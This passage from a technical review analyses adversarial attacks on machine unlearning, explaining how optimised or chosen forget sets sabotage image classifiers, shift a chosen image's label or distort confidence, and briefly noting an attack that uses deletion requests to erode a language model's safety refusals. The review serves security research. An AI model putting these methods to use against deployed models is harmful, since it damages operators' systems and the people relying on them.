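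The paper's headline memory saving of more than ten times covers only the memory that the program reuses from step to step, mostly for activations. Parameters and checkpoints still take up memory, so total peak memory fell by a factor of four to six for the larger models, which had up to 16 billion parameters. The standard method didn't fit on any available device for models above a billion parameters, so its figures at those sizes presumably come from the compiler's memory plan and not from a completed run. The tests used only two to eight inner steps. For a long run, an attacker would want both REPLAY for the states and MixFlow-MG for the activations.

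Neither paper tests an attack on unlearning. MixFlow-MG's code would need little adaptation for one, since it already returns the derivative with respect to the inner loss's other inputs along with the Hessian-vector product. In a forget-set attack, those inputs would be the submitted images.

The closest experiment is a poisoning attack by Engstrom and colleagues on a ResNet-9, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images, differentiated through all 12 epochs of training, and reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, under the same limits on pixel values, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. So gradients through a long training run can be useful as well as computable. But they were not limited to small changes to each image, and they could also change the labels.

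Engstrom and colleagues also had to change the victim's training procedure first. With standard training, tiny changes in the data altered the result so erratically that the hypergradients were often infinite and generally didn't help the search. They made training smoother by, among other things, moving the batch-normalisation layers and scaling down the network's final output. A forget-set attacker can't redesign a finished model like this, and GA's tendency to amplify early differences would probably make infinite hypergradients more common.

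A smoother substitute might get around this. When Engstrom and colleagues put their poisoned images into the training set of an unmodified network, its accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. But they trained that network from scratch on the poisoned data, whereas a deletion request has to damage a specific model that is already trained.

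## Experiments with altered images as forget sets

Huang and colleagues attacked two trained image classifiers, the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They randomly drew five forget sets each of 10, 20, 50 and 100 training images. They then altered the pixels in each set, ran the unlearning on the altered images and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

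For every set, they tried a grid of attack settings and kept the largest drop. An attacker without a copy of the model would have to guess the settings and would probably do worse.

Unlearning unaltered random images does little harm. After honest requests to unlearn ten CIFAR-10 images, the model still correctly classified an average of 97.9% of the retain set and 86.9% of the test images.

### White-box attacks

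On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack lowered the model's retain accuracy by 91 to 93 points on average at every request size. The most damaging 20-image set lowered it by 95.1 points, so the model classified fewer than one in twenty retained images correctly.

The lowest test accuracy that Huang and colleagues report is 3.6%, which is worse than chance. CIFAR-10's test set has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so a model that gave every image the same label would score 10%. The linear model that unlearning inverts fails in a similar way, although a single accuracy figure can't show that the network fails for the same reason.

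On ImageNet, the white-box attack lowered retain accuracy by an average of 32 points with forget sets of ten images and 97 points with sets of 100. The smaller drop probably reflects a weak search, because the black-box attack, which uses less information, averaged 69 points with ten images. A white-box attacker could exceed 32 points simply by running the black-box attack.

The search with exact gradients may have done worse for a few reasons. The black-box grid had nine times as many settings on ImageNet. The black-box algorithm also keeps its best candidates from one round to the next, whereas the white-box algorithm continues from its latest images even if the last step made them less harmful. If the original model classifies the ten images very confidently, the hypergradient may also be close to zero at the start. Huang and colleagues don't say which of these mattered.

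Keeping the alterations small weakens the attack relatively little. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, the drop was 92.8 points without a limit on the distance between the altered images and the originals, and 84.1 points with one.

The attacks on a single class had less uniform results. Huang and colleagues report the accuracy drop for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, counting only attacks that lowered accuracy on the other classes by less than 10 points. Most drops were above 50 points and one was 93.6, but another was only 17.1, so some classes are much harder to single out. If one class in ten loses 80 points, overall accuracy falls by eight points even if the other nine classes lose nothing, and an operator who tests the model after each deletion would almost certainly notice.

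### Unlearning in a single step

According to a footnote in the paper, unlearning takes a single step when the forget set is smaller than the batch size of 128, as it was for every request in the experiments. All of the damage to plain GA models therefore comes from one update.

This matters most for GA_GDR and GA_KLR, which include terms meant to protect the rest of the model. The attack seemed to work despite these terms. Across request sizes, the largest drop in retain accuracy ranged from 89.3 to 94.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 93.7 to 96.8 points on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack remains highly effective against unlearning with such terms.

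But if the variants also ran for one step, the protective terms could have had almost no effect, because at the original parameters the GA_KLR penalty has no gradient and the retain gradient in GA_GDR is close to zero.

The variants probably did run for one step, since a single pass over at most 100 images fits into one batch under any of the three algorithms. But Huang and colleagues also submitted 20-image requests designed for GA to operators running GA and GA_KLR, and the largest drop was 95.1 points under GA and 93.8 under GA_KLR. If both had taken one identical step on the same images, the two numbers would be equal. Additional steps could explain the gap, but so could a different learning rate or the effect of the retain images on the batch-normalisation layers.

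The same experiment covered all nine combinations of the algorithm the attacker assumed and the algorithm the operator ran. The largest drop was at least 91.3 points in every combination, and Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the exact algorithm. A request designed for GA_GDR did slightly more damage under GA_KLR (94.0 points) than one designed for GA_KLR itself (93.1 points), as one would expect if the three algorithms make nearly the same first step. The result shows that the attacker can be wrong about which of these three algorithms the operator runs, but not that a request designed against GA would harm a model whose operator uses a substantially different update.

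### Transfer to another model

In a more demanding test, of transfer between models, Huang and colleagues searched for harmful forget sets on a substitute, a ResNet-18 they had trained themselves. They then submitted these sets to a model whose training details they didn't know, taken from a 2023 machine unlearning competition.

| Images in the request | Average drop in retain accuracy (points) | Largest drop (points) |
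|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Ten images from the substitute model reduced the target's accuracy by about half, while 100 images hardly reduced it. With direct access to the target, both set sizes had been about equally damaging.

A plausible reason is that the search overfits to the substitute. A set of 100 images has ten times as many pixel values to adjust as a set of ten, so the search can more easily fit the peculiarities of one network. An attacker could average over several substitutes, as MetaPoison does, but would have to train them.

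Both models classify the same ten classes and learned from the same public dataset. An attacker who has to collect similar data and guess the architecture would face a harder problem than the one tested here. The attacker also needs to know in advance which search settings will transfer. If Huang and colleagues chose the settings by their effect on the target, even 48 points is an optimistic estimate.

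### Estimating the gradient from loss values

A black-box attacker draws a random direction Δ of length 1 in the space of all the pixel values, runs the unlearning on X + Δ and on X − Δ, and compares the two retain losses. The estimate of the hypergradient is

½[g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] · Δ

If g is nearly linear over this distance, half the difference in loss approximately equals ⟨∇g(X), Δ⟩, the slope along Δ. Multiplying this slope by Δ gives the part of the hypergradient in that direction. Using opposite perturbations also cancels the effect of curvature, which changes both losses equally.

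Suppose there are only two pixels and g = 3x₁ + 4x₂, so the true gradient is (3, 4). For Δ = (1, 0), half the difference between the two losses is 3 and the estimate is (3, 0), which matches the true gradient only in the first entry. For Δ = (0.8, −0.6), the two losses are equal and the estimate is zero, because this direction is perpendicular to the gradient.

Each estimate thus covers only one of many directions. With D pixel values, the average over all random directions is ∇g/D, which points along the gradient, but a single estimate is usually nearly perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between Δ and the gradient is typically about 1/√D in size, which is 0.006 for ten CIFAR-10 images (D = 30,720) and 0.002 for 100 images (D = 307,200). For a step of a given length, the black-box attacker therefore gains only a few thousandths of what they would gain with the exact gradient.

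Averaging over more random directions improves the gradient estimate slowly. With N directions, the cosine between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/(N + D)). To reach a cosine of 0.5, the attacker would need about D/3 directions, which is roughly 10,000 for ten images and 100,000 for 100. Huang and colleagues averaged five directions on ImageNet. They also removed a rule that skipped an update if neither of the two perturbations raised the loss, because it skipped too many updates on ImageNet.

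They measured the following drops in retain accuracy when the black-box search started from genuine training images:

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, average (points) | CIFAR-10, largest (points) | ImageNet, average (points) | ImageNet, largest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| 20 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 55.8 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 56.0 |

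The averages fall as the request grows, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the known weakness of such methods in high dimensions. That explanation is complicated by the attack doing more damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at every request size, even though an ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values. Averaging five directions makes up for only a small part of the difference in dimension. The ImageNet classifier may be easier to break with a single GA step.

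The ImageNet results also varied widely around their averages. For sets of 20 images, the standard deviation was 43 points, close to the largest possible for five numbers between 0 and 93 with an average of 60. Most of the sets must have either destroyed the model or done little to it, so an attacker with one attempt could not count on success. Results on CIFAR-10 were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 4 points for sets of ten.

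Huang and colleagues also started the black-box search from images that were never in the training set. They used images made of random pixels and photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Images in the request | Start from CIFAR-100 (points) | Start from random pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 26.6 | 65.3 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 20.9 |

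So an attacker who contributed nothing to the training data can still damage a model that accepts unchecked requests. Random pixels did more harm than genuine images at every size, possibly because the model never learned the labels given to noise images, so the forget gradient is large from the start. This can't be the full explanation, since the model never learned the labels given to the CIFAR-100 photographs either, and they did less harm than genuine training images. It is also unclear how much of the damage is due to the search, because Huang and colleagues list no result for unoptimised noise images, which may already be harmful to unlearn.

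### Two sets of figures that don't fit

According to the text of the 2024 preprint, the black-box attack reduced retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 89.6 points, but the largest drop in the accompanying table, the source of the figures above, is 42.1 points. The abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack, which is consistent with the text. In the table, test accuracy fell by at most 38 points, which would leave it at about 50%.

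This is the difference between a model that is no better than guessing and one that is still right half the time. The abstract still gave 8.5% when Huang and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper at ICLR in April 2025. The figures in the text and abstract could come from different runs than those in the table, and an 89.6-point drop isn't impossible, since the search from random pixels reached 67 points. But the table gives averages and standard deviations for every size, and nothing comparable supports the higher number. Until someone repeats the experiment, 42 points is the safer figure for an attack that starts from genuine images.

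The largest drops on the ImageNet holdout set are also odd. They were 88.7 points (white-box) and 86.3 points (black-box), but a standard ResNeXt-50 gets only about 78 to 81% of unseen ImageNet images right with its first guess (top-1 accuracy), so it can't lose that many points.

A relative drop of 88.7% from an accuracy of 80% would leave about 9%, but the abstract reports 0.4%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, fits better. Public ResNeXt-50 models reach about 94 to 95% on that measure, and five random guesses among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.5% of the time, close to the reported 0.4%. The fit isn't perfect, because 88.7 and 0.4 add up to a starting accuracy of only 89.1%. The holdout set may instead have contained images the model had seen in training. In either case, the attack removed almost all of the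 model's accuracy, but the ImageNet drops shouldn't be compared with top-1 results from other papers.

### Longer runs, other methods and language models

The most informative missing experiment is a many-step run of GA_GDR. After the first step on an adversarial forget set, the retain loss is very high, so the retain gradient is no longer negligible. From the second step on, the operator would be training a damaged model on good data, which might repair much of the damage. An attacker could anticipate this by unrolling the whole run and searching for images that still cause damage at the end of it. Nobody has shown whether such images exist, and the single-step results don't help predict whether they do. This matters less for plain GA, because a long run tends to ruin the model even with an honest request.

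The pixel attack still needs to be tested on other families of unlearning. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* covers retraining, sharded training, influence functions and Fisher unlearning, but it deletes only genuine training data, so it doesn't repeat the attack. Its formula for Fisher unlearning suggests that the attack would fail there, because the update is a Newton-style step computed from the remaining data, plus random noise. The submitted pixels could matter only by determining which stored examples the operator removes, and the attacker would then be choosing among genuine examples again. Influence-function unlearning uses the gradient of the submitted data, so it remains a possible target.

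Huang and colleagues leave language models to future work. The nearest experiment so far, in *Confess What You Know* (2026), involves no attacker. It compared two GA runs of 60 steps each on a language model that had learned facts about fictitious people. The first run unlearned 100 question-and-answer pairs that the model had learned. The second unlearned the same pairs plus 100 about the same people that the model had never seen. The average probability the model gave to correct answers about other people fell from 0.995 to 0.658 in the first run and to 0.412 in the second.

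The paper explains this with the first-order term of the expansion given earlier, the inner product of the forget and retain gradients. At each step, this product was much larger for the never-seen pairs than for the learned ones. The model had no specific memory of the never-seen pairs to erase, so unlearning them affected its general knowledge.

This shows that unfamiliar data can do harm over many steps and without any optimisation, which makes the image results more believable as a general warning. The harm was milder, though. The wording of the model's answers about other people worsened almost equally in both runs, with an overlap with the correct answers (ROUGE-L) of 0.640 in the first and 0.609 in the second. The model had mainly become less confident. The second request was also twice as large, so a comparison with 100 additional learned pairs would have shown more clearly that the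 unfamiliar data caused the harm.

An attack on a language model would be harder to optimise than one using images, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in the direction of the hypergradient but has to replace a word entirely. The hypergradient could still suggest which replacements to try, but the attacker would have to test them one by one.

Later work on malicious requests has mostly gone in other directions. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025) uses requests that look legitimate to undermine a language model's safety training, which damages its refusals rather than its accuracy. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, developed their own attack, DDPA, and published its code. Independently repeating the image experiments would take less work, at least on CIFAR-10, where a complete white-box search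 takes well under an hour on one GPU. It could settle the black-box discrepancy and include the missing multi-step runs of GA_GDR.

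## Harmful forget sets made of genuine training data

If an operator unlearns only its own stored copies of training examples, an attacker cannot alter the images. The attacker can still choose which examples to ask the operator to unlearn, and some combinations can damage the model even though every example was in the training set. In published tests, such requests have done less general damage than altered images but have often made a model misclassify a particular image.

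An attacker can normally request unlearning only for data they contributed. Some experiments below search the whole training set, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what one user could do.

### Turning a choice into a gradient

As before, each training example i has a weight w_i, which is 1 in the forget set and 0 outside it, so the weights in a request for m examples add up to m. If the request fits into one batch, GA computes

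θ1 = θ0 + (η/m) Σ w_i g_i

where g_i = ∇ℓ_i(θ0) is the gradient of example i's loss at the original parameters. No deletion service can delete 30% of an example, but the formula also gives a result for w_i = 0.3. With the weights relaxed to any value between 0 and 1, the damage has a slope with respect to each of them.

As derived earlier, if the attacker measures the retain loss on a fixed sample, that slope is (η/m)⟨g_i, v⟩, where v is the gradient of the retain loss at θ1. The dot product is the rate at which example i's loss rises as the parameters move from θ0 along v. To score all the candidates, the attacker can shift the parameters slightly from θ0 along v and record how much each candidate's loss changes. This takes two passes over the candidates and no second derivatives.

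The attacker can't simply pick the m highest scores, because v depends on the whole set. In the second-order expansion given earlier, the curvature term becomes

(η²/2m²) Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j g_iᵀH_r g_j

The terms with i = j each depend on one example, and the others depend on pairs. The effects of two individually harmful images may cancel out if their gradients point in opposite directions. A harmful set therefore needs gradients that reinforce one another, as well as long gradients and high curvature.

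If the retain loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, the expansion is a convex function of the weights, so its maximum over the allowed weights is reached at a corner, where every weight is 0 or 1. Under this approximation, some real forget set therefore does as much damage as any set of fractional weights. Gradient ascent may still stop at a poor corner, since there are so many. With other objectives, the best weights may be fractional, in which case the attacker keeps the m examples with the largest weights and reruns the unlearning to check that the rounded set still works.

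### The forget set that is hardest to erase

Fan and colleagues use relaxed weights to find examples that a model still recognises after unlearning. They

minimise Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ_u(w)) + γ Σ w_i² over w

where θ_u(w) stands for the parameters after unlearning and γ is a small constant. The first sum is the loss on the forget set, so the search looks for examples on which this loss stays low. In the unlearning run, the forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. The run therefore tries to minimise

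Σ (1 − 2w_i) ℓ_i(θ)

An example with weight 0 gets ordinary training, one with weight ½ has no effect, and one with weight 1 gets gradient ascent. The run starts from random parameters and lasts ten epochs, so it resembles retraining with gradient ascent on the forget set more than updating an existing model.

Unrolling ten epochs would be expensive. Fan and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the sign of each entry of the gradient:

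θ_{t+1} = θ_t − β · sign(∇ Σ (1 − 2w_i) ℓ_i(θ_t))

Every parameter moves up or down by exactly β at each step, however large its gradient is. Suppose two examples have gradients of 3 and −2 for one parameter. If the first has weight w and the second has weight 0, the combined gradient is 3(1 − 2w) − 2, which is positive for w below 1/6 and negative above it. Changing w from 0 to 0.1 therefore has no effect on the step. The derivative of the step with respect to w is zero everywhere except at 1/6, where the step reverses.

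The same is true of every parameter and every step, so the derivative of θ_u with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of the objective then reduces to

ℓ_i(θ_u) + 2γw_i

Computing it requires only running the unlearning and measuring the loss on each example, with no backward pass through the run. Each round of the search lowers each weight in proportion to its example's loss, then subtracts the same number from all the weights and clips them to between 0 and 1, so that they again add up to m. This shifts weight towards examples whose loss stays low even though the unlearning pushes it up.

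Two details of the published method are puzzling. Fan and colleagues say the squared term encourages sparse weights, but for a fixed sum of weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when all the weights are equal. With γ = 0.0001, the term has little effect either way. The step size is also very small. In 20 rounds with a step size of 0.001, two examples that start with weights of 0 and 1 can change places only if their losses differ by about 50 on average. Ascent could produce a difference that large, because it can raise the forget loss without limit, but the model would then be extremely wrong about some examples.

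### Why the shortcut can't find damage to the retain set

The sign-based shortcut works for this objective because the weights appear in it directly, as multipliers of the losses. The weights affect the retain loss on a fixed sample only through θ_u, whose derivative is zero, so the shortcut returns zero for every example and the search stays at its starting point.

First-order MAML fails on altered images with the same result but for a different reason. It treats a gradient as constant when it isn't, whereas a sign-based step is constant between jumps. Replacing one forget set with another can still reverse the steps of many parameters and produce a very different model, but a derivative taken between jumps does not capture this change.

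An attacker could write the retain loss as Σ (1 − w_i) ℓ_i(θ_u), which does contain the weights. The shortcut then gives a derivative of −ℓ_i for example i. Following this derivative moves weight to the examples with the lowest losses. This raises the average loss of the others by removing easy examples from the average, without searching for a worse model.

The attacker doesn't need the shortcut for one ordinary GA step, since the exact derivative for selection is already first-order. A longer run requires second derivatives or one of the approximations described earlier.

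### What happens when the operator unlearns the hardest set

Fan and colleagues chose the hardest 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set in this way and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The retrained model misclassified none of the forgotten images, compared with 5.28% when the forgotten 10% was chosen at random. Its test accuracy was 94.66%, slightly above the 94.38% for random sets. The error on the forgotten images was also zero when the chosen set contained 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data.

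The retrained model classified the 5,000 images perfectly, although it had never seen them. A membership test, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, identified 12.86% of the random forget set as unseen but none of the hardest set. Fan and colleagues conclude that the definition of exact unlearning as retraining may need re-evaluation. The result can equally be read as a criticism of the tests. Retraining removes the influence of the deleted images by construction, and the model may still classify them correctly because it learns the same things from the remaining images.

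Their own analysis supports this second reading. Models trained only on the examples outside the hardest forget set were about as accurate as models trained on sets chosen by methods designed to find a small but sufficient training set. On CIFAR-100, training without the hardest 5% or 10% was even more accurate than training on everything. In a task to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, much of the hardest set was blond women, who are easy to classify because hair colour and gender are correlated in that dataset. So the images hardest to erase seem to be the most redundant ones, which makes them a poor choice for an attacker who wants retraining without them to lower accuracy.

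Approximate unlearning can react quite differently to the same set. Fan and colleagues tested nine approximate methods, though not plain GA. The table gives test accuracy for some of them after a request for 10% of CIFAR-10:

| Unlearning method | Random forget set (%) | Hardest forget set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| Saliency unlearning | 94.0 | 94.0 |
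| Boundary expanding | 91.8 | 75.4 |
| Boundary shrinking | 87.5 | 72.1 |

Saliency unlearning and the two boundary methods all train the model to give forgotten examples a different label. With the boundary methods, the hardest set lowered test accuracy by 15 to 16 points more, and retain accuracy by 16 to 17 points more, than a random set did. Fan and colleagues explain that relabelling changes a model's behaviour a lot when the forget set consists of typical examples. If a model is trained to mislabel thousands of ordinary pictures, it will probably get similar pictures wrong too.

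This forget set is harmless under retraining but does considerable damage under two approximate methods, even though nobody optimised it for damage. A search for sets that increase the retain loss might find a more harmful one. But this set contains 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, and few attackers would control that much.

The method also works for choosing what an image generator should forget. From 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, Fan and colleagues selected the ten prompts that were hardest to unlearn. After unlearning, the generator still produced much the same pictures for these prompts, but not for a random selection.

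### The worst of 3,000 random sets

Huang and colleagues used a gradient-free search to test whether genuine images can harm a model that uses GA. They drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from CIFAR-10, unlearned each one separately and looked for the worst result. With ten images, the worst set raised the model's error on the retain set to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

An honest user is unlikely to submit such a set by accident. If more than one in 1,000 ten-image sets were even worse, 3,000 draws would have had about a 95% chance of including one. But an attacker with a copy of the model can run these trials in private. The white-box search on altered images took about 0.07 seconds per round, including a simulated unlearning run, so 3,000 trials at that speed would take about three and a half minutes.

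The test probably underestimates what an attacker could do. CIFAR-10 contains about 3 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of ten images, and random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier draws. An attacker could use the slopes (η/m)⟨g_i, v⟩ to replace the least harmful images in a set with more harmful ones and then recompute v. Huang and colleagues didn't try this. Even so, their worst set increased the error by 27 points, while the black-box search on ten altered images lowered accuracy by 39 points on average and the white-box search lowered it by 91 points.

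For GA, the danger was greatest when the forget set was small, possibly because GA averages the gradients over the set. Suppose one unusual image has a very long gradient. That gradient is divided by ten in a set of ten images and by 100 in a set of 100. Since the curvature term grows with the square of the gradient, the image alone contributes 100 times less damage in the larger set. Random differences between images also tend to average out as the set grows, so the most harmful sets drawn are closer to the typical one.

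Huang and colleagues repeated the test for exact unlearning with 500 random sets of each size. There, larger sets were slightly more harmful, because retraining without them leaves the model with less data. A theorem from Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, shows why a few deletions can do so little under retraining, at least for simple models. Suppose that the loss on any example changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, and that the loss curves upwards with a strength of at least M in every direction. Then retraining without m of N examples moves the parameters by at most

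2Lm / (MN)

For ten of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, this is 0.0004 · L/M. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses don't curve upwards everywhere, but the difference it identifies between retraining and GA still applies to them. In retraining, the deleted examples' influence depends on their share of the whole training set, whereas a GA step averages over only the m examples in the request, so ten images have the same influence on a model trained on 50,000 images as on one trained on 500.

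### Making a chosen image fail

Damaging a model's general performance is hard for an attacker who has only genuine examples. Making the model misclassify a single image is easier, and most attacks that work by choosing which genuine examples to delete have this aim. Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who has access to part of the training data and submits all the deletion requests at once. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen test image a particular wrong label.

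They begin with the inverse-Hessian update and pass each relaxed weight through a steep curve:

θ_u = θ0 + H⁻¹ Σ s(w_i) g_i, with s(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ(2w − 1)))

The number φ sets the steepness of the curve. If φ is 10, a weight of 0.4 counts as 0.12 and a weight of 0.6 as 0.88. The curve pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so rounding them at the end changes little. But its slope is almost zero near 0 and 1. With φ at 10, the slope at a weight of 0.1 is about 750 times smaller than at 0.5, so a weight that has fallen that low is unlikely to rise again.

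This attack does differentiate through unlearning, but through a single formula instead of a series of steps. If v is the gradient of the attack loss at θ_u and H stays fixed, the derivative with respect to w_i is

s′(w_i)⟨g_i, H⁻¹v⟩

The attacker solves one linear system for H⁻¹v in each round and then needs only one dot product per candidate.

Zhao and colleagues extended the attack to four other unlearning methods. The table shows how often the chosen CIFAR-10 image received the attacker's label:

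| Unlearning method | Random deletions (%) | Optimised deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order update | 8 | 80 |
| Inverse-Hessian update | 10 | 82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 6 | 78 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 4 | 74 |
| Sharded retraining | 13 | 67 |

For complete deletions, the first-order update is a GA step that sums the gradients instead of averaging them. The unlearning method Unrolling SGD adds back the gradients of the deleted data, computed at the initial weights. In amnesiac unlearning, the operator records how each training batch changed the parameters and reverses the changes from batches that contained the deleted data.

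The result for sharded retraining matters most for security, because the operator retrains the affected models properly on genuine data. The attack still succeeded in two cases out of three. Neither checking that deletion requests match the training set nor switching to exact unlearning would have stopped it. On Diabetes, a dataset of health survey answers, the attack succeeded 74% of the time against sharded retraining, although random deletions succeeded 47% of the time. Against the four approximate methods, the attack's success rate was at least 98%.

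In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Zhao and colleagues deleted between 1% and 5% of the training images, all from one class, and the success rate rose with the number of deletions. Random deletions from the same class had little effect at these sizes. The optimised deletions also worked better when the data was less redundant. In training sets that kept only 10% of the points in each cluster of similar examples, deleting the same number of points per cluster did more harm than in sets that kept 50%. This agrees with the finding that removing redundant images affects a retrained model least.

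The damage can spread to similar images. Zhao and colleagues took deletions designed for one test image and checked the 50 test images most like it. With amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, 85% of those images also received the attacker's label. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this, since 50 images are 0.5% of the test set.

Forget sets of genuine training data also transferred well between models when the attacker accepted any wrong label. Sets optimised on one of three network architectures succeeded in 68% to 100% of attempts against the other two. The altered images described earlier transferred much less reliably, especially in large sets, but the attacker used them for the harder task of ruining the whole model.

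Some harmful forget sets don't require optimisation. Zhao and colleagues deleted random records of white people from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in which white people were the minority. As they deleted more records, the model treated black and white people more differently. The same could happen without an attacker if members of one group are more likely than others to ask for deletion.

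### Requests that arrive one at a time

Zhao and colleagues also study a stream of requests to add, modify or delete data, where the attacker owns no training data but can tamper with other people's requests. The attacker may slightly alter the new data in a request, or turn a deletion into a modification that leaves an altered copy of the example in the training set. This goes beyond choosing among genuine examples, and requires control over other people's requests that an ordinary user would not have.

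The attacker tries to move the model towards a set of target parameters, which the researchers took from a successful batch attack. Tampering with every request would look suspicious, so the attacker also tries to alter few requests. Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a policy network that decides which requests to alter and how. The network takes the current model and the incoming request as input, and outputs a proposed alteration and the probability of using it. It learns from how close the model gets to the target after each update, so the method doesn't have to differentiate through the update.

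Over sequences of 300 requests, the policy, unlike random alterations, steadily reduced the distance to the target parameters on three datasets: a synthetic one, the Adult dataset, and images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7.

### Requests to correct data instead of deleting it

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning Attacks* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on operators who let users correct their data. The attacker asks the operator to replace a training image x with a slightly different image x − δ, perhaps claiming that the original contains noise. Each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The paper describes complete deletion as an extension, but the experiments use only modified images, so they are not evidence about deleting genuine data.

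With the first-order method, the operator raises the loss on the old images and lowers it on the new ones:

θ_u = θ0 − τ Σ [∇_θℓ(θ0; x − δ) − ∇_θℓ(θ0; x)]

The attacker changes δ to make a chosen test image receive a chosen label. If v is the gradient of the attack loss at θ_u, the derivative with respect to δ is

τ∇_x⟨∇_θℓ(θ0; x), v⟩, evaluated at x − δ

This is the same mixed-derivative product as in the one-step hypergradient for GA, so Qian and colleagues differentiated through an unlearning update with respect to pixels a year before *Unlearn and Burn*. For the inverse-Hessian method, they replace v with H⁻¹v, which they approximate using Hessian-vector products.

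In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classify pictures of birds as dogs. When the attacker could modify 6% of the training images, the attack succeeded about 76% of the time against the first-order method, 79% against unrolling SGD and 87% against amnesiac unlearning. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the first two methods, but against amnesiac unlearning it succeeded in 36.5% of attempts when the attacker modified 10% of the images. These figures come from only five sets of target images.

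The attack also worked against sharded retraining. When the data is split into five fragments and the five resulting models decide by majority vote, the attack has to succeed against at least three of them. Qian and colleagues succeeded in 75% of attempts when they modified 6% of the targeted data in three fragments, and in 97.5% when they modified 10%. Retraining offers no special protection because the modified images, submitted as corrections, become part of the new training set.

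### Changing a model's confidence

An attacker can also make the model's confidence misleading without changing its predicted labels. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* does this with genuine training data. For each image the attacker wants to affect, the attack selects from that image's nearest neighbours in the training data. It again replaces the 0/1 weights with numbers between 0 and 1.

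To make a model underconfident, the attacker minimises the gap between the probabilities of the predicted label and the runner-up. The loss is zero once the two are equal, so changing the predicted label doesn't lower it further. A second term makes the probabilities for the target image resemble those for typical examples with the same predicted label, so that the result looks less suspicious.

*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* avoids the two-level problem by assuming that unlearning moves the parameters only a short way. If c is the gradient of the attack loss at the original parameters, the first-order update changes that loss by approximately

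τ Σ w_i⟨c, g_i⟩

This expression is linear in the weights, so with a fixed request size an attacker could sort the examples and choose the m with the most negative dot products. The paper instead optimises the cosine between the gradient and the update, as in the gradient alignment described earlier. The cosine divides by the length of the update, and adding an example changes that length as well as the direction, so each example's effect depends on which others are chosen. The search starts from several random sets of weights and keeps the best result.

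For the first-order method, the attacker computes all of these gradients at the original parameters. The attacker uses the formula for the update but doesn't simulate an unlearning run or differentiate through one. The search therefore takes little compute, but its results can be inaccurate when the unlearning step is large.

The main experiment combined attacks that raise a model's confidence with attacks that lower it, and measured expected calibration error, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, optimised deletions increased the error for a ResNet-18's ordinary probabilities from 0.100 to 0.338, while random deletions left it at 0.100. The error also rose from 0.204 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.139 to 0.353 on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

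Some methods that correct a model's confidence after training reduced the problem, but none removed it. With isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to turn the model's scores into better probabilities, the error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 0.096 to 0.206. On ImageNet-100 it rose less, from 0.157 to 0.190. A doctor or an automated system that asks for human review when confidence is low would depend on the accuracy of these confidence scores.

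An attack published in April 2026 extends the selection of training data to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. It also replaces the two-level problem with gradient alignment, so it does not need to differentiate through an unlearning run. It chooses the examples by solving an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, so the solution is a set of complete examples with no fractional weights to round.

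### Data planted before training

An attacker who contributes data before training can prepare the examples and later request their deletion. At that point they are genuine training data. Both θ0 and the forget set now depend on what the attacker planted, so the outer objective becomes

g(P) = L_r(U(θ0(P), P))

where P stands for the planted examples, all of which the attacker later asks to delete. Its derivative contains the forget-set hypergradient and a second part that goes back through the original training. That second part starts from a_0, the derivative with respect to the original parameters. An exact calculation would unroll the training run as well as the unlearning run.

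If the operator retrains, the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through unlearning. In camouflaged poisoning, the final model is one trained without the cancelling examples, so the attacker can design the harmful examples with ordinary poisoning methods. Zhou and colleagues' DDPA and a 2026 attack on graph neural networks, which make predictions about items from the links between them, also use planted data.

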